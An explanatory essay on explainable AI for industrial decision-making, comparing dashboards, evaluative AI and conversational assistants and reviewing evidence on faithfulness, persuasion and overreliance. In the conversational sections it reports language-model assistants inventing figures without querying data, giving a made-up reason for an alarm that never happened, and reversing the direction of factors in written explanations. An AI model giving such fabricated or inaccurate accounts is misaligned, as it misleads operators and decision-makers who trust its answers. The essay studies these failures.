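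A better argument for showing the plant's process is that the display can include evidence that was not available to the model. Suppose half of all pump alerts are false, and a technician had worked on the vibration sensor that morning in 30 per cent of the false alerts but only 2 per cent of the true ones. If the screen shows this work, an operator who dismisses every alert that follows it avoids 15 false alarms in every 100 alerts and ignores one real failure. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how serious the failure is. An attribution could not have helped in the same way, because a disturbed sensor and a failing pump can produce identical readings.

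### The analysis of the data

A second group of researchers wants to explain how people built and tested the model. The Alan Turing Institute and Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, distinguish two kinds of explanation in their guidance *Explaining Decisions Made with AI* (2020). An outcome-based explanation gives the reasons for a particular result, while a process-based explanation shows that an organisation designed and used the system responsibly. PyKale's teaching page *Process transparency* likewise separates a system's logic from information about its design, development and deployment.

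*A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues, 2025) turns this into a framework called Holistic XAI. The table below applies its six components to the pump, using made-up details.

| Component | What the pump screen might show |
|---|---|
| Data | Three years of readings from 14 pumps, with 22 failures |
| Analysis set-up | The model predicts failure within seven days, and engineers tested it on pumps it had not seen |
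| Learning process | Engineers compared four kinds of model and chose the one that missed fewest failures |
| Model output | 60 per cent risk, with 35 points from vibration and 15 from temperature |
| Model quality | Technicians confirmed 24 of the last 40 alerts |
| Communication channel | One sentence for the operator and the full record for the engineer |

Paterakis and colleagues argue that most XAI research covers only the model's output, and that misunderstandings arise when data specialists hand their work to someone else. An engineer may think the job is done after delivering a ranked list of influential variables, but the person making the decision wants to know why one variable matters more than another, what would happen after a change they could make, and whether the data are reliable in all operating conditions. Their framework includes a bank of 112 questions for data scientists,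 data analysts and domain experts. An AI agent based on a language model would then choose and word the explanation for each group.

The record of past alerts is probably the most useful of these additions. An operator who knows that technicians confirmed 24 of the last 40 alerts can judge how seriously to take the next one. But the same figure accompanies every alert, so it cannot help the operator tell a true alert from a false one. Breaking the record down by operating condition would help more. If technicians confirmed 18 of 20 alerts during steady running but only 6 of 20 during start-up, the operator has reason to trust a start-up alert less.

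The details of how the model learned are harder to use. An operator with no training in machine learning can read that engineers compared four kinds of model, but cannot tell whether they compared them well. A complete record can also describe a bad analysis. *Agentic Dashboards* (2026), which proposes dashboards where AI agents analyze the data and record how they produced each result, acknowledges that being able to inspect an analysis does not make it correct. For example, the record might accurately show that an agent averaged the readings of a broken sensor.

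Explanations of the process behind a prediction therefore suit people who approve, audit or maintain a model, because they have time to read them and can reject the model. Operators rely on these people to have checked the model, and need only the parts of the explanation that are relevant to the alert.

### The user's decision

Most decision software gives an answer, then the reasons for it. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) argues instead for evaluative AI, in which the person chooses a possibility to consider and the software supplies evidence for and against it, without necessarily recommending anything. The pump screen would let a technician select "worn bearing" or "cavitation" and compare the evidence for each. Miller worries that a recommendation fixes people's attention on one answer, so explaining it leads them to defend or attack that answer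 when they should be comparing several.

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, built a version that calculates how strongly each piece of evidence counts:

weight of evidence = log [ P(*x* | *h*) / P(*x* | not *h*) ]

Here *h* is a possibility and *x* is an observation. The top of the fraction is the probability of the observation if the possibility is true, and the bottom is its probability otherwise. Suppose low inlet pressure accompanies 70 per cent of cavitation cases and 10 per cent of other pump faults. Low inlet pressure then has a weight of log 7, or about 1.9, in favour of cavitation. If the lubricating oil is free of metal particles in 20 per cent of worn-bearing cases and 80 per cent of others, clean oil has a weight of log 0.25, or about −1.4, for a worn bearing, so it counts against that fault.

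The software adds up the weights for each possibility. In the model that Le and colleagues used, adding them assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent once the true answer is fixed. Plant readings often break that assumption. With two vibration sensors on the same pump, for example, the software would count the same shaking twice.

In their experiments, members of the public judged whether a house would sell for a low, medium or high price, given six facts such as its age, location and quality of construction. Some participants saw the AI's answer and the evidence for it, others saw only that evidence, and the rest saw evidence for and against all three price levels but no answer.

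People who saw the evidence for all three levels made the best decisions, on a measure that also penalises misplaced confidence. Compared with people who saw a recommendation, they overruled the AI more often when it was wrong (a higher *o* in the earlier formula) but followed it slightly less often when it was right (a slightly lower *f*), with a net gain.

This result is one of the few in favour of any process-oriented explanation that is based on decisions rather than opinions. Its relevance to a plant is less certain, because participants who saw all the evidence relied more on it than on their own background knowledge. That may do no harm when an amateur is pricing a house, but it could be a serious drawback for an experienced operator, whose knowledge of the plant is a main reason for keeping a person in the decision.

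Zhang and colleagues tested a related idea on 32 professional pilots, who are closer to control-room operators in expertise and time pressure. The pilots had to choose an alternative airport after a problem during a flight, and the study compared four versions of the software. The first waited for the emergency, then ranked the airports and recommended up to three, with coloured marks showing where an airport barely met or failed a criterion. The second gave "continuous support", which marked possible problems at nearby airports, such as a wet runway, throughout normal flight but never recommended an airport. The third gave continuous support in normal flight and recommendations in an emergency, and the fourth had no AI.

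The argument for continuous support is that good pilots already have a second plan in mind before an emergency begins. A system that helps them maintain that plan lets them reason from the facts to a choice, whereas a sudden recommendation encourages them to start from the answer and work backwards to check it.

Zhang and colleagues found that continuous support helped pilots think beyond what the system covered, and that pilots accepted it better than recommendations alone. Pilots decided faster when they had both. Interruptions could break up their forward reasoning. The researchers had also expected continuous support to reduce overreliance, but they do not list that among their main findings.

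Control rooms, like cockpits, have long quiet periods and sudden emergencies. Before any alert, the pump screen could show that the standby pump is out for repair. Operators would then know they had no backup and could arrange one, and a later alert would need much less explanation.

In one of the study's medical examples, a team redesigned a warning system for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, to suggest laboratory tests that would reduce uncertainty about the patient. A pump screen could similarly suggest an oil sample to help distinguish a worn bearing from cavitation. This would give the technician new evidence rather than another explanation of the same readings.

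Evaluative AI takes more mental effort than following a recommendation. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), a clinical case study, recommends evaluative AI for important decisions where the person has time to explore. Miller accepts that recommendations may still be best for decisions made at scale. Those probably include the decisions of an inspector who has ten seconds per circuit board. Evaluative AI is much better suited to a maintenance technician who has a week to investigate a forecast.

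### Design and upkeep

Some researchers use "process" to mean the work of producing explanations and keeping them useful. Dhar and colleagues ask designers to settle who needs an explanation, what that person needs to know and how to deliver it before choosing a technique. They define an "operator" as anyone who uses a model's output at work, such as a doctor or banker. Operators need explanations that are quick to use and suggest an action, so Dhar and colleagues assign counterfactuals to them and attributions to developers and auditors. The Boxberg operators do not fit this scheme, because they rated signal contributions highest. Dhar and colleagues illustrate the scheme with an imagined case, so its assignments are best treated as starting points for asking real users.

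The EXPLAIN project uses explanations throughout a model's life. *EXPLAIN*, a page by ITEA, the research programme that ran the project, describes four additions to the usual development cycle. During training, plant experts work with machine-learning specialists, see explanations of the model's output and correct it. They then review the trained model's reasoning to check that it has learned relevant concepts. In operation, every output comes with an explanation, and users' feedback can trigger more of this interactive training.

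A hypothetical example shows why the early steps matter. Suppose technicians had fitted extra vibration sensors only to pumps they already suspected of being faulty. The model might learn that an extra sensor predicts failure, and it would do well in tests on the same data. An engineer with time to study the attribution would see the sensor's presence ranked first and recognise the problem before any operator received an alert. Without that check, hundreds of users might each have to catch the error while in a hurry.

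On the pump screen itself, this approach would add only the date of the last retraining, a button for reporting a false alert, and perhaps a note about what happened to the operator's previous report. Some reports may be mistaken, a risk that worried the Boxberg operators, so someone has to check them before the model learns from them, and that work is ongoing.

ITEA reports that the project produced a tool that lets people without machine-learning expertise set up visual inspection themselves, saving a lot of time and money. This is evidence that involving plant staff can make development cheaper, but it does not show whether inspectors who use the resulting system make better decisions.

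### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act requires some of this work for systems it classes as high-risk. The EXPLAIN guidebook cites Articles 13 and 14 as relevant to industrial uses that involve safety.

Article 13, on transparency, requires that the organisation using a high-risk system be able to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must supply instructions that cover the system's purpose, its accuracy, known circumstances that could create risks, and the arrangements for human oversight and maintenance. Where applicable, the instructions must also describe what the system can do to help explain its output. Most of this is the kind of information about the analysis and its limits that Holistic XAI includes.

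Article 14 requires providers to design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its abilities and limits, interpret its output, and disregard, override or stop it. The design must also enable them to stay aware of "automation bias", the tendency to rely too much on a machine.

Neither article prescribes a technique such as SHAP or a heatmap. Good documentation, training and a working override may satisfy much of what they require. An explanation that led operators to accept wrong outputs would be hard to reconcile with Article 14.

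Most industrial analytics will probably fall outside these rules. An industrial system can be high-risk if it is a safety component in running critical infrastructure, including water, gas, heating and electricity supplies. It can also be high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that needs an independent assessment under EU product law, such as certain pressure equipment. A model that protects a waterworks from dangerous pressure could therefore qualify, but one that schedules pump repairs at a paper mill normally would not. Software that monitors workers' performance or assigns tasks according to their personal traits can come under the Act's separate rules on employment, so developers of a fatigue dashboard would need to check its intended use.

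None of these duties applies yet, because an amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). They now start on December 2, 2027 for the uses that the Act lists directly, including critical infrastructure and employment, and on August 2, 2028 for systems that fall under product law.

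### How much context an operator can use

A pump screen with every addition described so far would show a tank level, an alarm history, a training record, two competing diagnoses and a feedback button. An inspector who has ten seconds per board and reads about four words a second would use all of that time to read 40 words. During an alarm flood, an operator has less than a minute for each alarm, including the time to act.

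Industrial users have complained about too much detail. In *Explaining Process Control Optimisation Recommendations via GradientSHAP and Implicit Differentiation* (2026), experts who read written explanations of recommended settings consistently skipped the breakdown of contributions and looked for the final recommendation. A reviewer with no background in SHAP could not follow the section explaining SHAP values. The researchers removed the raw values, put a one-sentence summary of the recommended action at the top, and rounded the numbers, so that "166.8 bar" became "165 bar".

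*Using Large Language Models and Knowledge Graphs to Improve the Interpretability* (2026) reports similar comments from a test in manufacturing. Participants wanted a short summary first, with optional detail after it, and sometimes found long explanations unnecessary or even counterproductive. Participants in the worker role gave more varied ratings than those in the developer role and occasionally found unexplained specialist terms confusing.

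In *User Frictions in Process Intelligence Dashboards*, Cetin and Lata (2026) surveyed users of dashboards that analyse business processes. Users who reported clear layouts, complete and current data, and measures relevant to their decisions also reported more confidence and better decisions. Cetin and Lata both work for Celonis, which sells such software. A survey of this kind cannot show that clear layouts caused the better decisions, but it does suggest that an operator may gain more from a correct label or an up-to-date reading than from another explanation.

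The preference for a recommendation at the top conflicts with the argument for evaluative AI, which would leave the recommendation out. The complaints don't show which design leads to better decisions, because people may like the ease of a recommendation even when it makes their decisions worse. The house-price experiment supports showing the evidence for every option, but its participants did not have to deal with alarms. The pilots' results suggest a compromise for control rooms, in which the dashboard provides the context during quiet periods and a brief recommendation when time is short.

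For a less urgent alert, the pump screen could begin with one line, such as "Check the supply tank: inlet pressure has been low since 10.05", and show the rest after a click. But if that line is wrong and the pump actually has a worn bearing, an operator who reads only the summary will go to the tank without seeing the evidence that could have corrected the mistake. Hiding details also means the designer has to guess which ones each operator will want.

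## The case for letting users question the system

People rarely have to guess what to explain to each other, because the listener can ask questions and follow up on the answers. An operator who learns that a cooling-water pump may fail might want to know whether the vibration began before or after someone raised the flow. A fixed screen that shows how much vibration and temperature each contribute to the risk may not answer that question. Supporters of conversational explanation want operators to be able to ask it in their own words.

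Even when a dashboard contains the answer, the user has to know where to look. Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla (2026) point out in *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* that users without training in machine learning find it hard to match a practical question to the right view. A technician who wonders what would lower the pump's risk may not know to look for a counterfactual explanation.

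*Towards User-Centered Prescriptive Process Monitoring Systems* (Kubrak, 2025) reports what people asked when they could question a system. The study used Kairos, a tool that tracks business cases, such as insurance claims, and recommends the next step. Kubrak added a chat based on a language model, and 12 process analysts used it to ask about one open claim. One of Kairos's methods recommended approving the settlement, and another recommended amending it.

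Of the questions, 55 per cent were about what the output meant, such as what a term referred to or what exactly to amend. Only 18 per cent were about why Kairos had made a recommendation, which is what feature attributions explain. This supports the complaint about fixed screens. But none of the analysts asked how accurate the recommendations usually were, so a tool that only answers questions would not have given them that information.

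### From a question to an answer

In most of these systems, the language model connects the user to other programs that make the prediction and calculate the explanation. *Explainability Assistant* (Krjutškov, Barbu and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system for models that forecast a building's energy use.

The software sends the language model the user's question, the earlier conversation and a list of functions, which are small programs the model can request. One function might look up a prediction, another calculate SHAP values, and another rerun the prediction model with a changed reading. The language model replies with the name of a function and its inputs. The software then runs the function, and the result appears as text, a table or a chart. The table below shows these steps for the question "Why is it at risk?", asked by a user who has just been looking at pump 7.

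| Step | Correct result | Possible error |
|---|---|---|
| Interpret the question | "It" means pump 7 | "It" means pump 9, mentioned earlier |
| Choose a function | SHAP values for pump 7 | A ranking for all pumps, or no function at all |
| Run the function | Vibration 35 points, temperature 15 | The same figures, from a faulty sensor |
| Put the result into words | "Vibration adds most to the risk" | "Overheating is the main problem" |

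Krjutškov and colleagues tested the first two steps on questions for which they knew the correct function calls. The best of four language models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, got 94 per cent right on one set of 100 questions and 93 per cent on a second, partly overlapping set. The lowest scores were 74 per cent. If errors are independent, a system with 94 per cent accuracy would interpret five questions in a row correctly only 73 per cent of the time. The assistant shows which functions it is about to run, so an attentive user can catch some mistakes.

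Ambiguous questions are harder. Barbu and colleagues tested newer models on 343 questions about heart patients. Some questions conflicted with the earlier conversation, so the model should have asked the user to clarify. One version of Gemma 4 handled 87 per cent of these conflicting questions correctly, but Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite handled 13 per cent because it nearly always ran a function anyway. When a user did not name a patient, some models chose patient 0 or patient 1 without saying so. If a model made the same mistake in a plant, a technician would get an accurate explanation of the wrong pump.

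A language model can also answer without running any function. One analyst asked Kairos how settlement approval time related to success. It answered that successful approvals took four to six days, but it had not searched the database, and nothing in the database supported that figure.

### When the words depart from the explanation

Mistakes in wording are harder to notice because the numbers may be correct. Kairos retrieved a figure of 90.14 per cent and described it as the probability of the next step, when it was the accuracy of the prediction.

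*Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) examined how language models turn SHAP values into written reasons for decisions about loans and jobs. The texts sometimes reversed the direction of an input's effect. In 86 per cent of these errors, the text presented something that had helped the applicant as a reason for rejection. One cause was the language model's learned associations. For example, having no checking account sounds bad for a loan applicant, but in one data set the prediction model counted it in the applicant's favour.

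The same could happen in a plant. Suppose a failure model has learned that heavily loaded pumps seldom fail, because technicians inspect them every week. A language model might still write that the heavy load is raising the risk, since most texts about pumps would suggest that. An operator would find this false explanation more plausible than the true one. It would also hide the odd pattern the failure model had learned, which the explanation should have exposed.

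Users can introduce errors too. Kairos raises an alarm when the probability of a bad outcome exceeds 0.7. One analyst misread the screen and asked why there had been an alarm at 0.3522. There had been no alarm, but the chat gave a made-up reason for one. A chat could confirm an operator's misreading of a trend in the same way.

Researchers have proposed two remedies for errors in wording. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) describes a checker that extracts each input's rank, direction and value from the text, compares them with the original SHAP table, and sends any mismatch back for correction. Barbu and colleagues instead keep the results from the language model and display them through fixed templates. This prevents the model from distorting the results, but also from summarising them. One participant noticed that the assistant tended to return a ranked table when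 asked for the single most important factor.

Two researchers rated the answers from Kairos and judged 98 per cent coherent but only 75 per cent correct, so a user could not have told correct answers from incorrect ones by how well they read. Of the ten analysts who completed a survey, nine agreed that the explanations were useful for their goals, but only one agreed that they helped in judging when to trust Kairos. The test covered a single claim, had no comparison group and used GPT-4 Turbo, a model from late 2023. Current models would probably make fewer mistakes.

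### Chatbots and dashboards on factory tasks

Figliè and colleagues compared a chatbot with a commercial dashboard made by Zerynth, using data from a simulated factory. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o and could search, filter and compare the data. Eighteen of the 20 participants had a background in computer science, and most were students. Each participant did one simple look-up and one harder task with each interface, so ten people used each interface on any given task.

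The two harder tasks were to find the cutting machine that would save the most money if it switched off when idle, and to choose machines for an urgent order.

| Task | Time with chatbot, compared with dashboard | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| First look-up | 41% shorter | Same |
| Second look-up | 8% longer | No clear difference |
| Cutting machine | 46% shorter | Chatbot better |
| Urgent order | 30% longer | No clear difference |

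Only the two time savings and the better accuracy on the cutting machine were statistically significant. Participants reported less mental effort with the chatbot on all four tasks, but the difference was clear only on the first. One participant described the chatbot as "one shot, in the sense that you ask, he answers".

When speed mattered, 15 participants would choose the chatbot and 3 the dashboard. When they needed to be confident in the answer, 18 would choose the dashboard and none the chatbot, because the dashboard let them see the data behind the answer. Some had asked the chatbot the same question again to see whether its answer changed, which used up part of the time it saved.

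The comparison probably overstates the chatbot's advantage, because the participants were new to the dashboard and some got lost in it. An operator who has used the same screens for years would know where to look. One of the researchers also had a commercial interest, as a senior employee of Zerynth, which provided the dashboard and access to GPT-4o.

A larger experiment used people closer to the intended users. In *Neither Replacement nor Panacea*, Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026) assigned 134 industrial decision-makers to a chatbot or a dashboard and gave them three tasks of increasing complexity. The chatbot reduced mental effort overall and saved time on the easier tasks, but both benefits shrank as the tasks became harder. Neither interface was consistently more accurate. People's ratings of their own data skills did not reliably predict who would benefit from the chatbot, which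 weakens the argument that conversation mainly helps those who struggle with charts.

In both experiments, people looked for facts in production data and did not have to decide whether to believe an AI's prediction. The results therefore show how well conversation helps people find information, but not whether it makes explanations more useful.

### The Explainability Assistant

Krjutškov and colleagues came closer to testing explanations. Three energy specialists with 10 to 20 years' experience used a model that predicts an office building's hourly electricity use from indoor temperature, outdoor temperature and past consumption. They answered five questions using Explainer Dashboard, a free tool with charts, tabs and sliders, and five similar questions using the assistant. The questions included which input contributed most to a prediction and how the prediction would change if the indoor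 temperature were 20 degrees.

The three specialists got 14 of 15 answers right with the dashboard and all 15 right with the assistant. All three gave the assistant the highest mark for ease of use and for willingness to use it again, while their marks for the dashboard varied. But they always used the dashboard first, so they had already practised before using the assistant. They also only had to find explanations, not decide whether a forecast was good enough to act on.

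The healthcare version alternated the order, but only five of its ten participants provided usable data, and those five had no clear overall preference. The researchers excluded the other five because their answers showed signs of improper AI use or other misconduct to get the payment.

When asked what had contributed most to one patient's prediction, four of the five participants answered correctly with the assistant. With the dashboard, all five named the factor that mattered most across all patients, because that ranking appeared beside the one for the individual patient. The assistant confused one participant, who thought the language model running the chat was also the model predicting heart disease. An operator who made that mistake might trust a failure forecast because the chat's answers are well written.

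### Decisions after a conversation

*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether conversation improves decisions. In the study, 306 people each judged ten loan applications, first alone and then with advice from an AI that was right 70 per cent of the time. Some saw only the advice. Others could also explore the same kinds of explanation through a dashboard, a chat with fixed questions, or a chat in which a language model answered whatever they typed.

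| | Advice only | Dashboard | Fixed-question chat | Language-model chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 62% | 65% | 67% | 63% |
| Kept their own correct answer when the AI was wrong | 57% | 29% | 23% | 11% |
| Average time for the study | 22 min | 34 min | 52 min | 62 min |

The differences in correct decisions were not statistically significant, and every group did worse than the AI alone. More worryingly, the second row shows that people who had the right answer gave it up far more often when they could explore explanations, and most often with the language model. They also understood which factors influenced the AI less well than people who used the dashboard. Another version of the chat, based on Miller's evaluative AI, directed people to the factors behind their own first judgement, but it was no better than the ordinary fixed-question chat.

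The participants were members of the public judging strangers' finances, and an operator with years of experience might be harder to talk out of a correct answer. Still, participants took almost three times as long with the language-model chat as with the advice alone, and their decisions were not clearly better.

In *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026) gave people a better chance to correct the AI by training a model of bicycle rentals on too little data, so that it made visible mistakes, such as predicting more rentals in strong wind. All 42 participants saw charts of how each input affected the prediction. Some could ask a language model about the charts, while the others had a page of written questions and answers.

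Both groups predicted rentals better than the model, with an average error of 99 bicycles compared with the model's 121. But the chat group did no better than the other at predicting rentals, understanding the model or finding its weak points. Participants made little use of either kind of help, and a study of 42 people could easily miss a modest benefit. No group went without the charts, so the improvement over the model may have come more from common sense about cycling in the wind than from the charts.

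Evidence from maintenance is more limited. *Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Network for Industrial IoT Predictive Maintenance* (2026) reports that five maintenance engineers accepted 82 per cent of a language model's recommendations over 20 incidents. A high acceptance rate is good only if the engineers accepted the right recommendations, and the survey did not measure that.

### Which tasks suit conversation

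A dashboard should be better for watching a plant and comparing readings at a glance, and conversation should be better for investigating a particular case. None of these experiments tested whether dashboards are better for watching, but the argument is strong. An operator cannot ask about a problem they have not noticed, whereas a trend line can catch their eye. Several of Figliè and colleagues' participants similarly said that the dashboard was useful when they did not yet know what to ask. Conversation is also a poor fit for an inspector with ten seconds per circuit board, because they would spend most of that time typing.

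The results on comparison are mixed. The chatbot did better at comparing several cutting machines to find the most wasteful one, probably because it could do the arithmetic. It had no advantage in choosing machines for the urgent order. Figliè and colleagues also cite a 2003 experiment by Speier and Morris, in which people were more accurate with text queries on simple tasks and with a visual interface on complex ones.

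The best evidence that conversation helps people investigate a single case is the healthcare study, where the assistant kept people's attention on the right patient. That supports using conversation to get a specific fact about one machine. But a real investigation may involve a dozen such facts and several possible causes, and the experiment with 134 decision-makers suggests that conversation helps less as tasks become more complex.

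A maintenance technician with a week to examine a pump could still benefit from having both a chat and a dashboard. The trends would stay on the screen, and each chat answer would link to the readings it came from. If the answer was that inlet pressure fell before the vibration began, the technician could check the two curves. All three people Barbu and colleagues interviewed wanted some combination of chat and dashboard, but the researchers have not yet built one or tested whether users would check the answers.

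## The case against relying on explanations

Linking a chat answer to the readings behind it helps only if the technician looks at those readings and can tell from them whether the answer is right. Sceptics doubt that people usually do either. They also question whether the reasons shown on a dashboard are the model's real reasons, and whether an operator has time to read them when something goes wrong at the plant. Each doubt depends on different assumptions, so it may apply to one dashboard and not to another.

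### Whether the explanation describes the model

Most explanations of a black-box model come from a second program that analyses the model after engineers have built it. An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what the model did. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that no such explanation can be completely faithful, because one that reproduced every calculation would make the original model unnecessary. If an explanation agrees with the model 90 per cent of the time, it is wrong in one case in ten, and since users cannot tell which, Rudin concludes that they cannot trust it at all.

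An explanation can also match a model's predictions and still give the wrong reason for them. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial program that predicts whether people in the American justice system will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica built a simple model to imitate it, found that their imitation depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. But race is correlated with age and criminal history in the data, so COMPAS may have used only those. In a plant, an imitation might attribute a pump alert to hot weather when the original model had used the pump's load, which rises in hot weather.

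Different explanation methods often give conflicting accounts of the same prediction. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, and 21 had often met such conflicts. Two explanations might differ in which inputs are ranked highest, in the order of those inputs, or in whether an input raised or lowered the prediction. The researchers then showed conflicting explanations to 24 data scientists and asked which they would rely on. In 86 per cent of responses, participants used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know how to decide. Operators are in a worse position because a dashboard normally shows only one method's result, with no sign that another would differ.

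*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) traces much of the disagreement to choices that users rarely see, such as what a method substitutes for a missing input. Suppose a model predicts failure from motor current and ignores bearing temperature, although the two readings always rise together. The baseline is 10 and today's prediction is 60. SHAP can fill in the missing current in either of the two ways described earlier.

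| How SHAP fills in the missing current | Prediction from temperature alone | Current's share | Temperature's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any current from past data | 10 | 50 | 0 |
| Only currents that normally accompany this temperature | 60 | 25 | 25 |

In the second row, whichever reading comes first adds all 50 points and the other adds none, so each gets 25 on average. Both rows follow Shapley's formula, but the first shows which readings the model uses, and the second shows which carry information about its prediction. The second could mislead an operator who knows the temperature sensor is unreliable into dismissing an alert that never depended on that sensor. Sarpong and Commey point out that the two versions agree only when the inputs are independent.

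Even a single method can give unstable explanations. SHAP compares each case with a random sample of background data, and *Explaining Deep Learning-based Anomaly Detection in Energy Consumption Data* (2025) notes that the explanations can vary with the sample. *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation* (2026) reports that SHAP values were stable for models that detect faults in energy systems but highly sensitive to small input changes for a neural network that models energy. Replacing the model can also change the attributions, as the Infineon example suggested. When models make the same predictions but have different attributions, *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) links the difference to the type of model. A software update could therefore change the bars on a dashboard even if the pump and the predictions stayed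 the same.

These are good reasons to test an attribution method before operators see it, but they do not rule out every explanation. If a program reruns the model with the bearing at 71°C and the alert disappears, the counterfactual is true of the model, even if it is incomplete. The signal contributions at Boxberg are parts of the anomaly score itself, so they accurately show how the score adds up. For other attributions, Sarpong and Commey propose a checklist of assumptions to report. *AGOP-IxG* (2026), which found no single method best in all conditions, recommends choosing one by measured accuracy instead of reputation. An engineer could do this by planting a known fault in test data and checking whether the method identifies the right sensor.

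### Persuasion

A faithful explanation can still do harm if it makes a wrong output more convincing. In *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025) warn of an illusion of understanding, in which people think they understand how a model works when they have only read a plausible reason. The argument assumes that people judge an output by how sensible its reason sounds, and that the reasons given for wrong outputs sound as sensible as those given for right ones. The second assumption often holds in a plant, where a disturbed sensor can produce the same bars in an explanation chart as a worn bearing.

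*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) adds that people can go wrong whatever the explanation contains. They feel confirmed if it matches their expectations, and if it doesn't, they may find it easier to explain the difference away than to question the AI. This is consistent with the loan experiment by He and colleagues, in which people who explored explanations gave up correct answers more often.

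However, persuasion can raise accuracy when the AI is better than the person. Suppose an AI is right 95 per cent of the time, and explanations lead people to follow 97 per cent of its correct outputs instead of 95 per cent, but to overrule only 40 per cent of its wrong outputs instead of 60 per cent. Over 10,000 decisions, people would make 190 more correct decisions when the AI is right and 100 fewer when it is wrong. Fok and Weld accept that this may be useful where the rules require a human decision and the AI is more accurate. It is a bad trade-off where the AI's rare errors are the dangerous ones, because catching those errors is a main reason for having a person there.

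Explanations can also lead people to reject good advice. Martens and colleagues imagine a credit officer who receives the 20 most important SHAP values, cannot make sense of them, and ignores a model that would have improved the bank's lending. They conclude that explanations can be vital, but a poor one may do more harm than a prediction with no explanation.

### Whether a person can check the answer

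According to Fok and Weld, an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it helps the person verify the AI's answer. For example, finding a way through a large maze is slow, but checking whether a marked path crosses a wall is quick. By this standard, an explanation of a single decision does not have to be faithful to how the AI reached it. A path that the AI worked out afterwards would be as useful as the one it originally used. The weights of a large linear model would be completely faithful, but nobody could use them to verify an answer.

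Suppose an AI rejects a circuit board and circles a scratch. The inspector can look at the circle for two seconds instead of searching the whole board for ten. If the scratch cuts through a copper track, the inspector knows the board is faulty without having to trust the AI.

The circle can help an inspector confirm a fault, but it can't show that a board is sound. If the circle contains just a reflection, the board may still have a fault somewhere else, so the inspector has to search it anyway. If the AI passes a faulty board, it draws no circle for the inspector to check. An accurate circle speeds up correct rejections and exposes some false ones, but it does little about missed defects, which usually cost more than false rejections.

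Suppose a dashboard warns that a pump will fail, and lists vibration at 35 points and temperature at 15. The operator can check that both sensors work and that these are sensible reasons to expect a failure, but neither check shows whether this pump is failing. Fok and Weld describe two ways in which such an explanation misleads. The operator may accept a false alert because the AI's reason is plausible, or reject a true one because the reason is bad. An operator who dismisses a bad reason without rejecting the alert still gains little, because they have to diagnose the pump from scratch.

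The best reply is that a list of sensors can show where to send someone for evidence that does settle the question, as the Boxberg operators hoped. The form of the explanation affects how well this works. *SHapley Estimated Explanation (SHEP)* (2025), on diagnosing machine faults, notes that explanations drawn on a raw signal mostly mark moments of impact and often fail to reveal the fault. Researchers have therefore begun to express explanations as frequencies. A technician might then compare a highlighted frequency with the known rate of impacts from a damaged part of a bearing.

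Checking an AI's recommendation is harder when it is presented as the best option. Fok and Weld use the example of a maze with three exits, where the task is to find the nearest one. A marked path to one exit proves that a route exists, but a person would need to see the shortest path to each exit to tell which is nearest. Similarly, a dashboard that recommends a machine setting would have to show the alternatives, and comparing them would still depend on the dashboard's model of the plant.

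Forecasts are harder still to judge, because chance affects the outcome. If a pump has a 60 per cent risk of failure and survives, the forecast was not necessarily wrong. Fok and Weld therefore object to the usual definition of appropriate reliance, which depends on whether the AI turned out to be right. They would ask whether the person followed the AI or their own judgement according to which was more likely to be right. An operator who would be right 60 per cent of the time alone chooses sensibly in following an AI that is right 95 per cent of the time, even when the AI turns out to be wrong.

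To support their theory, Fok and Weld list 29 tests from earlier studies. In the five where they judged that the explanation let people check the AI's answer, people working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. None of the other 24 gave clear evidence of this. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld sorted the explanations themselves after the results were known. The five successes also involved mazes and question answering, not industrial work.

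### The maze experiments

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested a similar idea in five experiments with 731 people. Participants had to decide which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI was right 80 per cent of the time, about as often as people working alone. Some participants saw only its answer, and others also saw a highlighted path. Whenever the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall.

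On small and medium mazes, the highlighted path made no clear difference to overreliance. On large ones, 50 squares wide, it reduced overreliance, and people made more correct decisions. Written directions, such as "left, up, right", were no better than no explanation, presumably because following them took a lot of effort. In another version, the path turned blue after crossing a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong answer. Raising the reward for each correct maze from 1 cent to 50 cents also reduced overreliance.

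Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that overreliance is partly a choice. People weigh the effort of checking against the benefit of being right, so they will use an explanation that makes checking much easier than doing the task themselves. This is good evidence that explanations can do more than persuade. The written directions did not increase overreliance, so showing an explanation does not always persuade people.

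But the maze tasks were unusually favourable to explanations because every wrong answer came with a visible flaw, which a false pump alert may not have. Vasconcelos and colleagues note that SHAP gives only a rough idea of how a model works and does not necessarily show whether its prediction is correct. Their results favour circling a scratch over listing feature weights as a form of explanation.

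### Time to read

During a process upset, an operator may have no time to read even good explanations. Suppose 5 per cent of alerts are wrong, and reading the explanation for 15 seconds lets an operator catch half of the errors they would otherwise miss. On average, they then have to read 40 explanations, which takes ten minutes, to catch one error. That may be worthwhile on a quiet shift, but during an alarm flood other alarms will go unanswered in that time.

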